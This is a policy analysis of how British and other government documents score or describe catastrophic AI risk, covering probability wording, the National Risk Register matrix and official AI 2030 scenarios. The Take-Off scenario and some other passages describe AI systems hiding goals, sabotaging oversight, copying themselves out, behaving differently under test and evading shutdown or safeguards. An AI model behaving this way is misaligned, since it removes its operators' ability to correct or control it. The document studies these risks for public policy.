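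The original scoring was rather harsh on readers who gave a narrower range than the official one. If the official range was 55–80% and a reader answered 60–75%, the reader got an agreement score of only 60%, despite having understood the phrase correctly. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) rescored the answers so that a narrower range inside the official one counted as full agreement.

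| What readers saw | Average agreement, original scoring | Average agreement, rescored |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 60% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Even with the more lenient scoring, only about half of the average reader's range fell inside the official range when the reader saw words alone. Annexes A and B have a table at the back, which probably helps less than the link did, since the link sat next to each statement.

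Readers had the most trouble with phrases for low probabilities. In the original analysis, best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Readers also put "almost no chance" above its official range. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes the same pattern in earlier research, in which people overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones. So the experts behind Annex A may have meant one in a thousand while some readers thought of something closer to one in ten. However, none of these experiments used a statement about human extinction, and interpretations depend on context, including how severe the outcome is.

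PHIA chose its phrases to match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. The public's average interpretations of the American phrases fit the official ranges reasonably well, but many individual readers can be far off even when the average fits. Professional analysts don't always share their organisations' definitions either. Wintle and colleagues cite a study of Canadian analysts, checked against a small British group, whose understanding of the phrases did not match the official scales.

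### Would numbers be better?

Mandel and Irwin also tested numbers without words. They showed 1,202 people a forecast, based on the NATO scale, about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or die. Some read "likely" or "unlikely", some read the phrase with its numerical range, and some read only the range. Both versions with numbers produced better agreement than words alone on all three measures. Adding the words to the numbers brought no further benefit.

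PHIA's yardstick already equates "highly unlikely" with a range, 10–20%, which weakens the usual argument for verbal scales. PHIA is right that "14%" would suggest more precision than most judgements deserve, but "10–20%" doesn't have this problem. The worry about false precision is therefore a good reason to prefer ranges to single figures, but not to prefer words to ranges.

Probability words can also imply a recommendation. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that verbal probabilities conveyed implicit recommendations more clearly than they conveyed probabilities, while numbers did the opposite. In an earlier experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though a control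 group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. Annex A contains both "insufficient evidence to rule out", which encourages concern, and "highly unlikely", which encourages calm, so readers can choose the phrase that suits their view.

Writers can exploit this vagueness. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) ran two experiments and found that people chose their language to persuade. In one of the experiments, academics described research results to government policymakers. There's no evidence that the officials who wrote Annex A did this, but a numerical range would have given readers less reason to suspect it.

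Intelligence agencies have tried using numbers to express probability. In 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency piloted percentages for probability and letters for confidence in the sources, but later discontinued the pilot, according to NIU. A Canadian intelligence unit had more success between 2004 and 2011 with phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Its staff resisted at first, partly because the figures might look like scientific measurements, but got used to using them.

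### The bottom of the scale

Printing the numbers beside "remote chance" would not make the term precise enough, because its range includes both 1 in 25 and 1 in a million. In a world of 8 billion people, a 1 in 25 chance of extinction corresponds to 320 million expected deaths, and a 1 in a million chance to 8,000. A government that believed the first figure would treat AI as an emergency, while one that believed the second might reasonably put most other risks first.

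The scale's design causes this problem. Official scales are typically symmetrical and have five to nine steps, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. This suits questions such as whether one country will invade another, where both answers are often plausible and analysts mainly need to say which is more likely. For extreme losses, the ratio between two probabilities matters more than the difference, because doubling the probability doubles the expected loss. The top of the "highly likely" range is only 1.125 times the bottom, while the top of the "highly unlikely" range is twice the bottom, and the ratio for "remote chance" has no limit.

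The American scale has a different flaw, which is that it starts at 1%. An analyst who used "almost no chance" for a one-in-a-million event would overstate its probability by a factor of at least 10,000. The IPCC uses "exceptionally unlikely" for chances below 1%, and Wintle and colleagues suggest that some words may need to be reserved for ranges as narrow as 0–1%. Such a phrase would distinguish a one-in-200 risk from a one-in-fifty risk, but not from a one-in-a-billion risk.

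Officials could instead state very low probabilities as odds, in steps of ten, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000". They would need experts who can tell those steps apart, and for existential risk from AI there are no past cases to check their estimates against. An honest range might be as wide as 1 in 20 to 1 in 100,000. Ministers would find that harder to use than "highly unlikely", but they would see how far the experts disagreed.

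## How does a national risk register score AI, and where would extinction fit?

The officials who compile Britain's National Risk Register do not score AI itself, which they treat as a chronic risk. They score around 90 possible emergencies for likelihood and impact, including cyberattacks and terrorist attacks that AI could make easier. Extinction would probably fail the first test they apply to any scenario. If they scored it anyway, it would get the same score for deaths as any disaster that killed more than 1,000 people.

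### Choosing the scenario

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) was the first edition to follow the structure, content and method of the classified assessment it is based on, so readers can see in some detail how officials score each risk. For each of the 89 risks, the responsible department first wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario, excluding "highly unlikely variations".

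The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published internal guidance that explains why departments need a common rule for which version of a risk to submit. Without one, one department might submit the mildest version of its risk and another the most extreme, and nobody could compare the two. The guidance also requires each scenario to rest on suitable background information, such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent.

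Extinction has no dataset or precedent, and it is the most extreme AI scenario, so a department would normally discard it and write up something milder. A supporter of including it could point out that the guidance lists datasets and precedents only as examples of evidence, and that a well-reasoned argument might also count, but a department would have to interpret the rule very loosely to accept this.

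Officials give no figure for how unlikely a scenario must be before departments discount it. Their wording is confusing because the register's own likelihood table uses "highly unlikely" for a 5–25% chance. If departments discounted everything that improbable, they would have to delete nearly the whole register. The 2023 edition includes an accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory, with a chance below 0.2%. Departments must therefore be using "highly unlikely" in its ordinary sense when they choose scenarios and in a technical sense when they score them. A low probability does not by itself exclude an event, and the people writing the scenario decide where the cut-off lies.

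### Scoring likelihood

Departments then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the assessment period, which is two years for malicious acts and five years for everything else. They convert the percentage into a score from 1 to 5.

| Score | Chance in the period | Yardstick phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | "Unlikely" up to "almost certain" |
| 4 | 5–25% | "Highly unlikely" |
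| 3 | 1–5% | "Remote chance" |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | "Remote chance" |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | "Remote chance" |

Officials widened "highly unlikely" from its usual 10–20%, which closes the gaps on either side. They also split "remote chance" into three bands, which makes that phrase less vague. The lowest band still has no floor, so chances of 1 in 600 and 1 in a billion both score 1. The top band is also wide, because the UK government considers all the risks in the assessment relatively unlikely and has little need to separate 30% from 90%.

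Departments assess accidents and natural hazards using data, models and expert analysis. They assess attacks by weighing the attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. An AI system that escaped human control would be hard to classify because the escape would be an accident on the developer's part, but the system might then behave much like an attacker, with its own objectives and the ability to pursue them.

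The choice would affect the score. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the chance of such an event is 0.08% a year. Over two years that is about 0.16%, which scores 1. Over five years, the period used for accidents, it is about 0.4%, which scores 2, so classifying the event as an accident would move it one column to the right.

### Scoring impact

Officials score each scenario from 0 to 5 on seven kinds of damage and combine the results into one impact score. The 2023 edition gives these thresholds for deaths and cost.

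| Level | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Each impact level represents roughly five times the deaths and ten times the financial cost of the one below. A cyberattack that cost £20 billion and killed nobody would score the same for cost as an attack that killed 2,000 people would score for deaths.

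The scales have hardly changed since. The UK Government's guide to the 2026 edition keeps the five likelihood bands, the two periods, the seven kinds of damage and the names of the levels, but it describes a catastrophic risk only in general terms, as one with large numbers of casualties and high costs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a moderate risk means up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds, as it did in 2023. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is probably still 1,000 deaths.

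The deaths counted are mostly British, because officials concentrate on damage within the country even when the event happens abroad. This probably explains why both the 2023 and the 2026 editions put a nuclear miscalculation between other countries in the "significant" row of the matrix, level with flooding and with low temperatures and snow. An AI disaster that killed a million people overseas but did little damage in Britain could score lower than a severe winter.

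Departments also rate their confidence in each score and draw lines from the dot on the chart to show the range of uncertainty. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in the 2026 edition, the likelihood of a major digital outage ranges from 1% to above 25%, and its impact from moderate to catastrophic. Officials evidently plot risks without precise estimates, so uncertainty alone can't explain why AI has no dot.

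### Two attacks on one matrix

Suppose terrorists use an AI model to help design a pathogen. In one scenario the outbreak kills 2,000 people in Britain, and in the other it kills everyone on Earth. Both are malicious attacks, so officials would estimate their likelihood over the next two years. The probabilities below are invented, and the calculation assumes populations of 69 million in Britain and 8 billion worldwide.

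| Event | Chance in two years | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths in Britain | Expected deaths worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that kills 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Extinction | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 5 | 690 | 80,000 |
| Extinction, at far longer odds | 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 5 | 0.07 | 8 |

The matrix puts extinction in the same box whether its chance is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion, a 10,000-fold difference. The attack looks worse than extinction because it is in the same top row but one column further to the right. Measured by expected deaths in Britain alone, the attack is the bigger danger if the chance of extinction is 1 in a billion, but extinction accounts for 69 times as many deaths as the attack if the chance is 1 in 100,000.

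The open-ended levels cause this. Deaths and likelihood both rise about fivefold with each level, and continuing that pattern in both directions shows how wide a range the open-ended levels cover. Level 5 would stop at 5,000 deaths, the death of everyone in Britain would fall in level 11, and the death of everyone on Earth would fall in level 14. On the likelihood scale, a chance of 1 in 100,000 would score −2.

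Because the steps are the same size, adding the two scores gives a rough ranking by expected deaths, though officials do not do this. On the extended scales, the attack gets 2 + 5 = 7 and extinction gets −2 + 11 = 9, counting only British deaths. On the real scales, the attack still gets 7 but extinction gets 1 + 5 = 6, so the limits of the scales reverse the order.

The top impact level already covers ordinary entries of very different sizes. In the pandemic scenario for 2026, up to half the population falls ill. If one in a hundred of those people died, the toll would be about 345,000, more than 170 times that of the attack, but the impact score would still be 5. The matrix doesn't show which catastrophe is larger, so readers have to check the text of each scenario.

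### Acute, chronic and AI

The classified 2022 assessment left out chronic risks, which governments usually deal with by changing policy. The 2023 register followed it and gave only a few pages of unscored examples, including AI, climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime.

In August 2023, the UK government acknowledged that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". It gave two mild examples: AI could increase harmful misinformation and, if Britain handled it badly, make the economy less competitive. Two months later, the Government Office for Science wrote that it could not rule out an existential threat.

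The register's matrix covers only discrete emergencies, so it leaves out some of the largest present harms as well as the most speculative ones. The 2023 register puts the cost of organised crime in the UK at £37 billion or more a year and deaths from antimicrobial resistance at 7,600 a year. If they were scored like emergencies, organised crime would get the top mark for impact because of its cost, and antimicrobial resistance because of its deaths. Both would also get the top mark for likelihood, since they happen every year. That would put them in the upper right-hand corner of the matrix, which is empty in the 2026 edition. Fraud with cloned voices and a takeover by AI are at opposite ends of the usual debate, but officials leave both off the matrix for the same reason, so ministers can't use the register to decide which deserves more money.

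The UK government published the next edition, *National Risk Register 2025*, in January 2025. Officials had begun to reassess risks continuously instead of in one large exercise every few years, which should suit a technology that changes quickly. But they kept the same likelihood scale and still scored only acute risks.

In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked Jarvis whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis did not say yes or no, but replied that officials keep every entry under review so that the register has "the most appropriate scenarios to inform emergency preparedness and resilience activity". He added that the 2025 edition referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's own AI register covers loss of control. He gave no likelihood or impact score from that register, so his answer confirms that officials have considered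 the danger but not how serious they think it is.

The new edition appeared on 14 July. In its press release, the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), the government counted seven new risks and linked several of them to the rapid spread of AI. The guide to the register describes these additions:

- a cyberattack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
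- a cyberattack on water infrastructure
- digital resilience failure, meaning a mass IT outage like the one of July 2024
- interference in the democratic process
- significant disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas network

The press release also mentions a cyberattack on police systems, which would bring the additions to eight, and neither document explains the difference. None of the eight is a loss-of-control scenario.

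In this edition, AI appears mainly as something that makes other emergencies more likely. The UK Government notes that AI can automate cyberattacks and make them possible for less skilled attackers. Departments must now also provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, show up in acute events and make them worse. This is sensible, because a hospital that has lost its computers needs the same help whether a person or an AI wrote the malicious code.

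The scores are too coarse to show what AI contributes. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the register gives cyberattacks on data, water and police systems the same likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact. If better AI models doubled the chance of an attack on a water company from 6% to 12%, its likelihood score would still be 4.

### The Chronic Risks Analysis

When officials dropped chronic risks from the register, they promised a separate process for them. That process produced the *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025, by the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science. It contains no probabilities because, according to the UK Government, the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes the usual probabilistic assessments less effective.

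For most of the 26 risks this is a good reason. Officials use the register to assess whether an event will happen in the next two or five years, but climate change and population ageing are already happening. Planners want to know how far they will go and what they will affect. Officials therefore reviewed the research on each risk, held workshops about possible futures and mapped which chronic and acute risks were likely to contribute to one another.

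The argument is weaker for a sudden loss of control over AI, because that has never happened and the first question is still whether it will.

The four-page AI chapter deals mainly with frontier AI, and most of it concerns near-term harms. Officials describe biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, images of child sexual abuse, breaches of privacy and copyright, and rising energy use. They also discuss employment, including the possibility that income tax receipts will fall as fewer people work. The longer-term uncertainties they list include how many jobs AI will displace and the possibility of an arms race that would make it harder for countries to agree on controlling misuse.

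The chapter does not mention loss of control or extinction. The closest officials come is a remark, in a diagram of connected risks, that people may use frontier AI to design biological weapons. They also write that progress could outpace safety measures, and mention "serious and novel security risks" without saying what these are. Officials probably knew about loss of control, because they cite Annex A in the chapter, though they cite it for the fact that AI systems can generate content and pass exams.

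Gradual loss of control has a stronger case for inclusion in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* than sudden loss of control, so its omission is even more surprising. The 2023 discussion paper compared it to climate change, which has its own chapter. The government also defines a chronic risk, almost word for word, as a long-term challenge that slowly erodes a country's way of life, and gradual loss of control fits that definition.

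The chapter also contains little about more capable systems. Officials report that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months (an eightfold to sixteenfold increase each year), and that the models' capability has grown with it. Yet the section on the future deals almost entirely with larger versions of existing problems, when the obvious question is what models might be able to do after five more years of this growth.

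The advice to readers may reinforce this. Officials suggest that organisations combine several chronic risks into a scenario and follow it for 20 years or more. They warn against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives" and say the future will most likely be a mixture of good and bad, like the present. If a discussion becomes too bleak, they say, the organiser should ask about the upside, and if it becomes too hopeful, about the downside. This is good practice for a company planning its workforce, but it would steer a group away from considering extinction regardless of the evidence. However, officials also recommend an exercise in which participants reject nothing as too improbable.

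A year later the emphasis was much the same. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office's progress report on the government's plan for national resilience, described AI as a source of "large, overlapping risks" to the economy, jobs and social trust, giving deepfakes and cyberattacks on supply chains as examples.

### A tool for emergency planners

The government's defence is that people are asking the register to do a job it was not designed for. The Cabinet Office calls it a planning tool, not a prediction. A hospital manager can use a scenario about a power cut to decide how much generator fuel to store, but has no comparable use for a scenario in which everyone dies.

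The cap on impact makes sense from this point of view because a disaster with more than 1,000 deaths already calls for the full national response, and a planner gains little from knowing that another disaster would be a thousand times worse. Officials choose a representative range of risks, without claiming that the list is complete, and prepare for the consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity. National stockpiles and expert response teams are useful whatever the cause.

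This is a convincing reason to leave extinction out. Governments could only act against it beforehand, through regulation, research or international agreements, and a register of emergency responses isn't the place to plan those. Its absence from the register therefore doesn't show that officials consider the risk small.

The defence is less convincing for disasters that people would survive. An AI agent that copied itself across data centres and disrupted payments for a week would be a discrete event and would need an emergency response. Some of that response would be the same as in any other outage. But somebody would also have to do things that stockpiles don't help with: decide which computers to disconnect, get developers and cloud companies to act within hours, and work out whether the system was still running somewhere else.

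Critics can also point to the pandemic. Before 2023, the register's worst case was an illness like influenza, but the disease that arrived was not influenza. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* says officials chose the 2020 influenza scenario based on what it was reasonable for the National Health Service to plan for. If officials choose scenarios partly by the country's capacity to respond, their plans are most likely to omit the dangers it is least able to handle, which could easily include loss of control over AI.

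A House of Lords committee had criticised the government's risk assessment more broadly in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), finding it too centralised and too secretive. The committee was also concerned that the country had not prepared properly for severe events. The UK government says the inquiry and advice from the Royal Academy of Engineering informed the review that led to the 2023 edition of the register. Officials published much more of the classified assessment. They also extended the assessment period for accidents and natural hazards to five years but kept it at two years for malicious acts.

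The longer window is an improvement, but it may still be too short for loss of control, which could take more than five years to prepare for. Officials limit the window because they can only assess likelihood with confidence over fairly short periods. Extending it to 20 years would cover more risks but make every score less reliable.

Officials have, however, changed what counts as a plausible scenario. In the 2026 register, they ask planners to prepare for "disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has yet identified. Pandemics have happened many times, but this specific threat has no precedent. Officials have also begun to treat part of a chronic problem as an acute one. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* lists disinformation among the slow challenges, and a year later the new entry on democratic interference covered the deterioration of online information around elections.

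Officials could do the same for AI. The register's rules allow an additional scenario when it would "require significantly different planning", and a survivable loss-of-control incident seems to meet that test. Its likelihood would be very uncertain, but officials have plotted the risk of a digital outage despite similar uncertainty.

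## How do governments plan when they decline to give a probability?

Loss of control over AI does not appear on the national risk register's matrix, but in the Government Office for Science's five AI scenarios for 2030, British officials described in some detail how it might happen. They considered the likelihood of each scenario "outside the scope" of their work.

The office's reason is deep uncertainty, in which people don't know the odds and may not even be able to list the possible outcomes. A minister who asks what AI will have done to Britain by 2030 can't list the outcomes and work out the chance of each, as a roulette player can with the wheel's 37 pockets. She can still test a policy against several very different stories about the future, which planners call scenario planning.

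For AI, collecting more data can narrow deep uncertainty, though not remove it. The office goes too far when it says that more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software task that leading models can finish on their own about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The office cites these figures itself, and they make some forecasts for 2030 much harder to defend.

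### How 32 futures became five

Officials worked out the method in 2023, in time for the Bletchley Park summit, and explained it in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). With help from more than 70 experts, they began with 27 open questions and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", meaning factors that matter a great deal and are very hard to predict:

- how capable AI becomes
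- who owns it and who can use it
- how safe it is
- how widely people and businesses use it
- how well countries cooperate

Officials defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030 for each of five factors. For example, AI might be open to almost any developer, or a few large companies might control it. Officials admitted that this was "unrealistically binary", but it gave them a manageable 32 combinations.

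They then used morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many interacting parts that are hard to quantify. Analysts compare each outcome with every outcome on the other axes and ask whether the two could exist together. Five axes with two ends each give 40 such pairs. Each pair occurs in eight of the 32 combinations, so if experts decide that one pair makes no sense, they can discard all eight.

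Thirteen combinations remained. Each only had to be coherent, so it could still be unusual. Experts thought very capable AI fitted best with tight company control and poor safety, but one final scenario combined it with open access and another with fairly good safety.

Finally, experts voted for the five scenarios they considered "sufficiently diverse and interesting". This makes sense for an exercise meant to broaden people's thinking, but a likely scenario could easily have lost the vote because it was uninteresting, so the five are not a sample of likely futures.

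Officials also left out any future that was "largely benign or favourable". They assumed no new British policy in the scenarios, and most experts thought a good outcome would require some. This omission probably affected how people reacted. When a research company discussed the scenarios with 32 members of the public, participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, and the office acknowledged that its focus on risks had probably contributed to this. Participants also preferred the scenario in which AI disappoints.

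### The five scenarios of 2026

For the June 2026 edition, officials treated job losses and the use of AI as separate uncertainties, which brought the total to six. They scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. The ends of the scales are relative, so a 1 for capability still means AI substantially more capable than in 2026, and a 5 for security allows for some malicious use.

Six axes with two extremes each would give 64 combinations, and six axes with five possible scores each would give 15,625. The office did not publish a new count. It rewrote the old scenarios, merged two about very advanced AI into one, and added a scenario called Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities.

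| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job loss | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for security means safer AI, while a high score for job loss means AI replaces more workers. The scores are rough labels, not measurements. The office gives Slow Burn a 3 for access in the main text but a 2 in an annex.

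In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and AI mostly assists workers. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but cheap models that anyone can download spread widely, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. In the next two scenarios, AI can do most of the work in a remote desk job. Under Augmented Growth, people still supervise most of this work, new jobs appear and allied countries agree on safety standards. Under Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, unemployment in Britain reaches recession levels and much of the profit goes abroad.

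### Take-Off

Take-Off is the only one of the five scenarios in which the world's leading AI system secretly works against its operators. Companies have automated AI research, so each generation of systems helps to build a better one. From 2029, the best systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The leading American companies have joined a partnership with the US government, which gets the most advanced systems first. Close allies wait several months, and the public waits several months more. China has nationalised its AI industry and is not far behind, and the race leaves little time for safety.

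During training, the leading system developed unintended goals of resisting control and gaining influence, which it hides well. It secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and the fixes seem to work. By 2030, its operators have given it significant control over critical systems.

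Catastrophe appears not in the 2030 scenario but in a short outlook to 2040, where officials suggest that AI systems might try to keep or extend their power by launching cyberattacks, misusing dangerous science or winning over powerful people. They add, "In the most extreme case, this could pose an existential threat." They do not explain how any of these actions would lead to extinction, and they warn that outcomes become much more uncertain after 2030.

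The story also contains many familiar near-term harms. Unemployment rises above recession levels even though the economy is growing as fast as it did in the post-war boom. Only half of the people AI replaces find new work, and many young people prefer AI companions to human friends.

Some near-term harms also increase existential risk. As AI takes over intellectual work, the remaining staff approve recommendations they struggle to understand, which gives the system more freedom to pursue its hidden goals. An employer who replaces an experienced team with AI both adds to unemployment and removes people who might have noticed that something was wrong.

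### Safe AI can still take jobs

The separate score for job losses shows that safety and employment need not improve together. Slow Burn and Transformation Economy both score 4 for security, but 1 and 4 respectively for job loss. In Transformation Economy, AI systems generally do what their operators want, which helps make them attractive substitutes for people. Officials note that secure systems need less human supervision, so successful safety research could increase unemployment.

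Officials had already concluded in the 2023 edition that controlling AI systems and preventing their misuse would not be enough. One of its scenarios, AI Disrupts the Workforce, had the top score for safety, but people still lost their jobs and poverty rose.

The security score is also an incomplete guide to loss of control. In Open Frontier, where progress has slowed, operators occasionally lose control of AI systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown. The national risk register lacks this sort of survivable emergency. Transformation Economy has a much better security score, but people there lose control passively. They override AI less and less, and officials expect them to become "increasingly disempowered" even if the systems remain secure.

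### "Potentially even existential harms"

One of the Government Office for Science's key findings for 2026 is that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". Its 2023 wording was more cautious. Annex A concluded only that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat. The first set of scenarios left existential harm out of its key findings, and the main text reported that many experts saw "few plausible routes" to it.

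The statements are logically close, since nobody can rule out something that could happen. The main change is that existential harm is now more prominent. It is a headline finding, without a reminder beside it that many experts doubt it, and officials have written a fuller account of how AI might come to threaten humanity.

In the closest scenario from 2023, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, a powerful AI system had passed the agreed safety checks, but evaluators suspected that it might behave differently when it recognised a test. Some experts considered a catastrophic outcome implausible by 2030, while others thought it plausible enough to plan for. In Take-Off, the AI does behave differently when it recognises a test, and the security score has fallen from 4 to 1. In 2023, officials also treated runaway self-improvement as a "wildcard", meaning it was possible but not likely by 2030. Rapid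 self-improvement is now part of a main scenario. These changes don't show that officials think an existential catastrophe has become more probable, because they gave no estimate of their own in either edition.

The phrase "without government intervention" also leaves open whether intervention would prevent the harm, because officials excluded new British policy from every scenario and so did not test its effect. In Take-Off, Washington and Beijing make most of the important decisions, so British ministers could act early and competently and still have little influence on the leading system.

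### Five stories without odds

There are good reasons not to give each story a probability. Planners who hear that one future is the most likely may prepare only for that one. A detailed story is also improbable because it has many parts. If each of six features had an independent, even chance of coming true, the chance of all six would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Ministers could therefore learn little from a low probability for the whole of Take-Off about the chance of something similar and just as bad. The stories also overlap, and the office expects the real future to combine elements of several.

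Readers can easily assume that five scenarios presented side by side are equally likely, with a 20% chance each. AI progress slows in two of them, continues in two and accelerates in one, so this would imply a 40% chance that it slows, a 40% chance that it continues and a 20% chance that it accelerates. These figures depend on how many scenarios officials happened to write about each possibility, not on any expert's estimate. In the 2023 set, two of the five scenarios had the top score for capability. Merging them cut the implied chance of such powerful AI from 40% to 20%, although nobody had found evidence that it was less likely.

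Press coverage can easily omit the caveat. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a Global Government Forum article for civil servants, says that the scenarios are not predictions but does not mention that officials declined to estimate their likelihood.

Some users of the scenarios choose their own weights. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted them, it assumed AI would be highly capable and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That assumption may be sensible, but it gives no weight to the two slowdown scenarios, in which a hospital programme that relies on very capable AI would be most likely to waste money.

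The office also judged likelihood in some of its own findings. It expects a few large companies to keep dominating frontier AI, which counts against the Open Frontier scenario, where many companies and countries compete. Officials could also have published a range of expert estimates for individual features of the scenarios. For example, experts could estimate the chance that AI will outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, which is a clearer question than the chance of a whole scenario and would have a more useful answer.

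### Robust decision-making

The usual method for planning without probabilities is robust decision-making, which researchers at RAND developed in the early 2000s. Analysts start with a set of possible policies rather than a forecast of the most likely future. They use a computer model to test each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, look for the conditions in which it fails badly, and then change it or combine it with another policy to remove the weakness. Water agencies in the American West have used the method to plan for drought.

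The Government Office for Science recommends a simpler exercise called stress-testing. Staff take a policy through all five scenarios and ask where it would work, who would gain or lose, and what they would need to change now. This can expose a plan that depends on one scenario and identify measures that help in all five. In 2023, officials named three such "low regret" areas: reducing bias in AI, improving people's AI skills and working more closely with other countries.

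Analysts can measure regret as the gap between a policy's result and the best result available in the same future. The table below compares three ways of spending the same budget, using invented figures for the net benefit to Britain in billions of pounds.

| Policy | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up the use of AI | 6 | 3 | 8 | 2 | −20 | 50 |
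| Retrain workers | 1 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 25 |
| Test and control AI | −1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 30 | 7 |

In Take-Off, retraining is worth £5 billion and control is worth £30 billion, so a government that had chosen retraining would have a regret of £25 billion. Control is the best policy in only two of the five futures, but its largest regret is far smaller than that of any other policy. A cautious minister could choose it on that basis without using any probabilities.

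Analysts can also calculate how likely a scenario would have to be to change the decision. Suppose that exactly one of the five scenarios will happen, that the four other than Take-Off are equally likely, and that ministers want the highest average benefit. Speeding up the use of AI is then the best policy if the chance of Take-Off is below about 2%, retraining is best between 2% and 9%, and control is best above 9%. Ministers would need to know only which of these ranges the probability falls in. The official phrase "remote chance" is too broad for this because it covers 0–5%, which includes values in both of the first two ranges.

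The answer depends heavily on the figures for Take-Off. If control were worth £3 trillion there, because it might prevent a catastrophe, it would be the best policy whenever the chance of Take-Off was above about 1 in 1,000. If Britain had so little influence over an American system that control was worth only £5 billion, control would not be the best policy at any probability. Drought planners have river models checked against decades of measurements, but nobody has a comparable model of what a deceptive AI system would do, or of how far a British testing programme would reduce the danger.

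Minimising the largest regret also causes problems when one possible loss is enormous, because the rule ignores probability. With £3 trillion at stake, it would favour control even if control cost hundreds of billions of pounds in every other future and Take-Off had a one-in-a-billion chance. Ministers therefore can't use the rule to decide how much insurance is too much. The table also compares fixed packages, so it does not show whether to spend £10 million or £10 billion on control. To decide that, ministers would need to know how much protection each additional pound buys and have at least a rough idea of the odds.

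Choosing only low-regret measures avoids overspending, but it leaves out measures that are vital in one future and of little use in the others. For the scenario Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, officials wanted developers to prepare ways of recalling and containing a model well before anyone needed them. If AI turned out to be less capable than expected, much of that preparation would go unused, like most fire insurance.

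### Watching for signs

Governments can also start with modest measures and decide in advance what evidence would make them do more. The office asks departments what they would need to monitor to know which future was approaching. Choosing which signs to monitor is difficult, as events in November 2026 showed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) said that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Later that month, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could advance faster than human control and sought a G20 agreement for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

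The incidents would fit both the early stages of Take-Off and Augmented Growth, in which dangerous incidents lead developers to make AI safer and persuade countries to cooperate. A quiet year would not rule out Take-Off, because the system in that scenario hides its goals and the fixes appear to work.

Developers can check an AI system's reasoning to some extent in the Augmented Growth story, but not in Take-Off. Research on how to do this would help ministers distinguish a safe system from a deceptive one, and they could fund it now without first agreeing on how likely each story is.

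## How do other governments draw the line?

Britain leaves loss of control off the matrix in its risk register but describes it at length in its AI scenarios, so even one government can use two rules for deciding whether to include the same danger. Rules vary more between countries. In the United States, standards officials accept only risks that researchers have already studied, Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of global catastrophes to cover AI, and intelligence analysts look mainly at the next year. These rules often determine whether a document mentions catastrophic AI risk at all, before anyone considers how likely it is.

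### Only risks that researchers have studied

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide to generative AI from the American standards agency, sets the strictest rule. It covers only risks that had "an existing empirical evidence base" when it was written, and excludes "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future" systems.

They named 12 risks:

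- information that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- false content that a model presents with confidence
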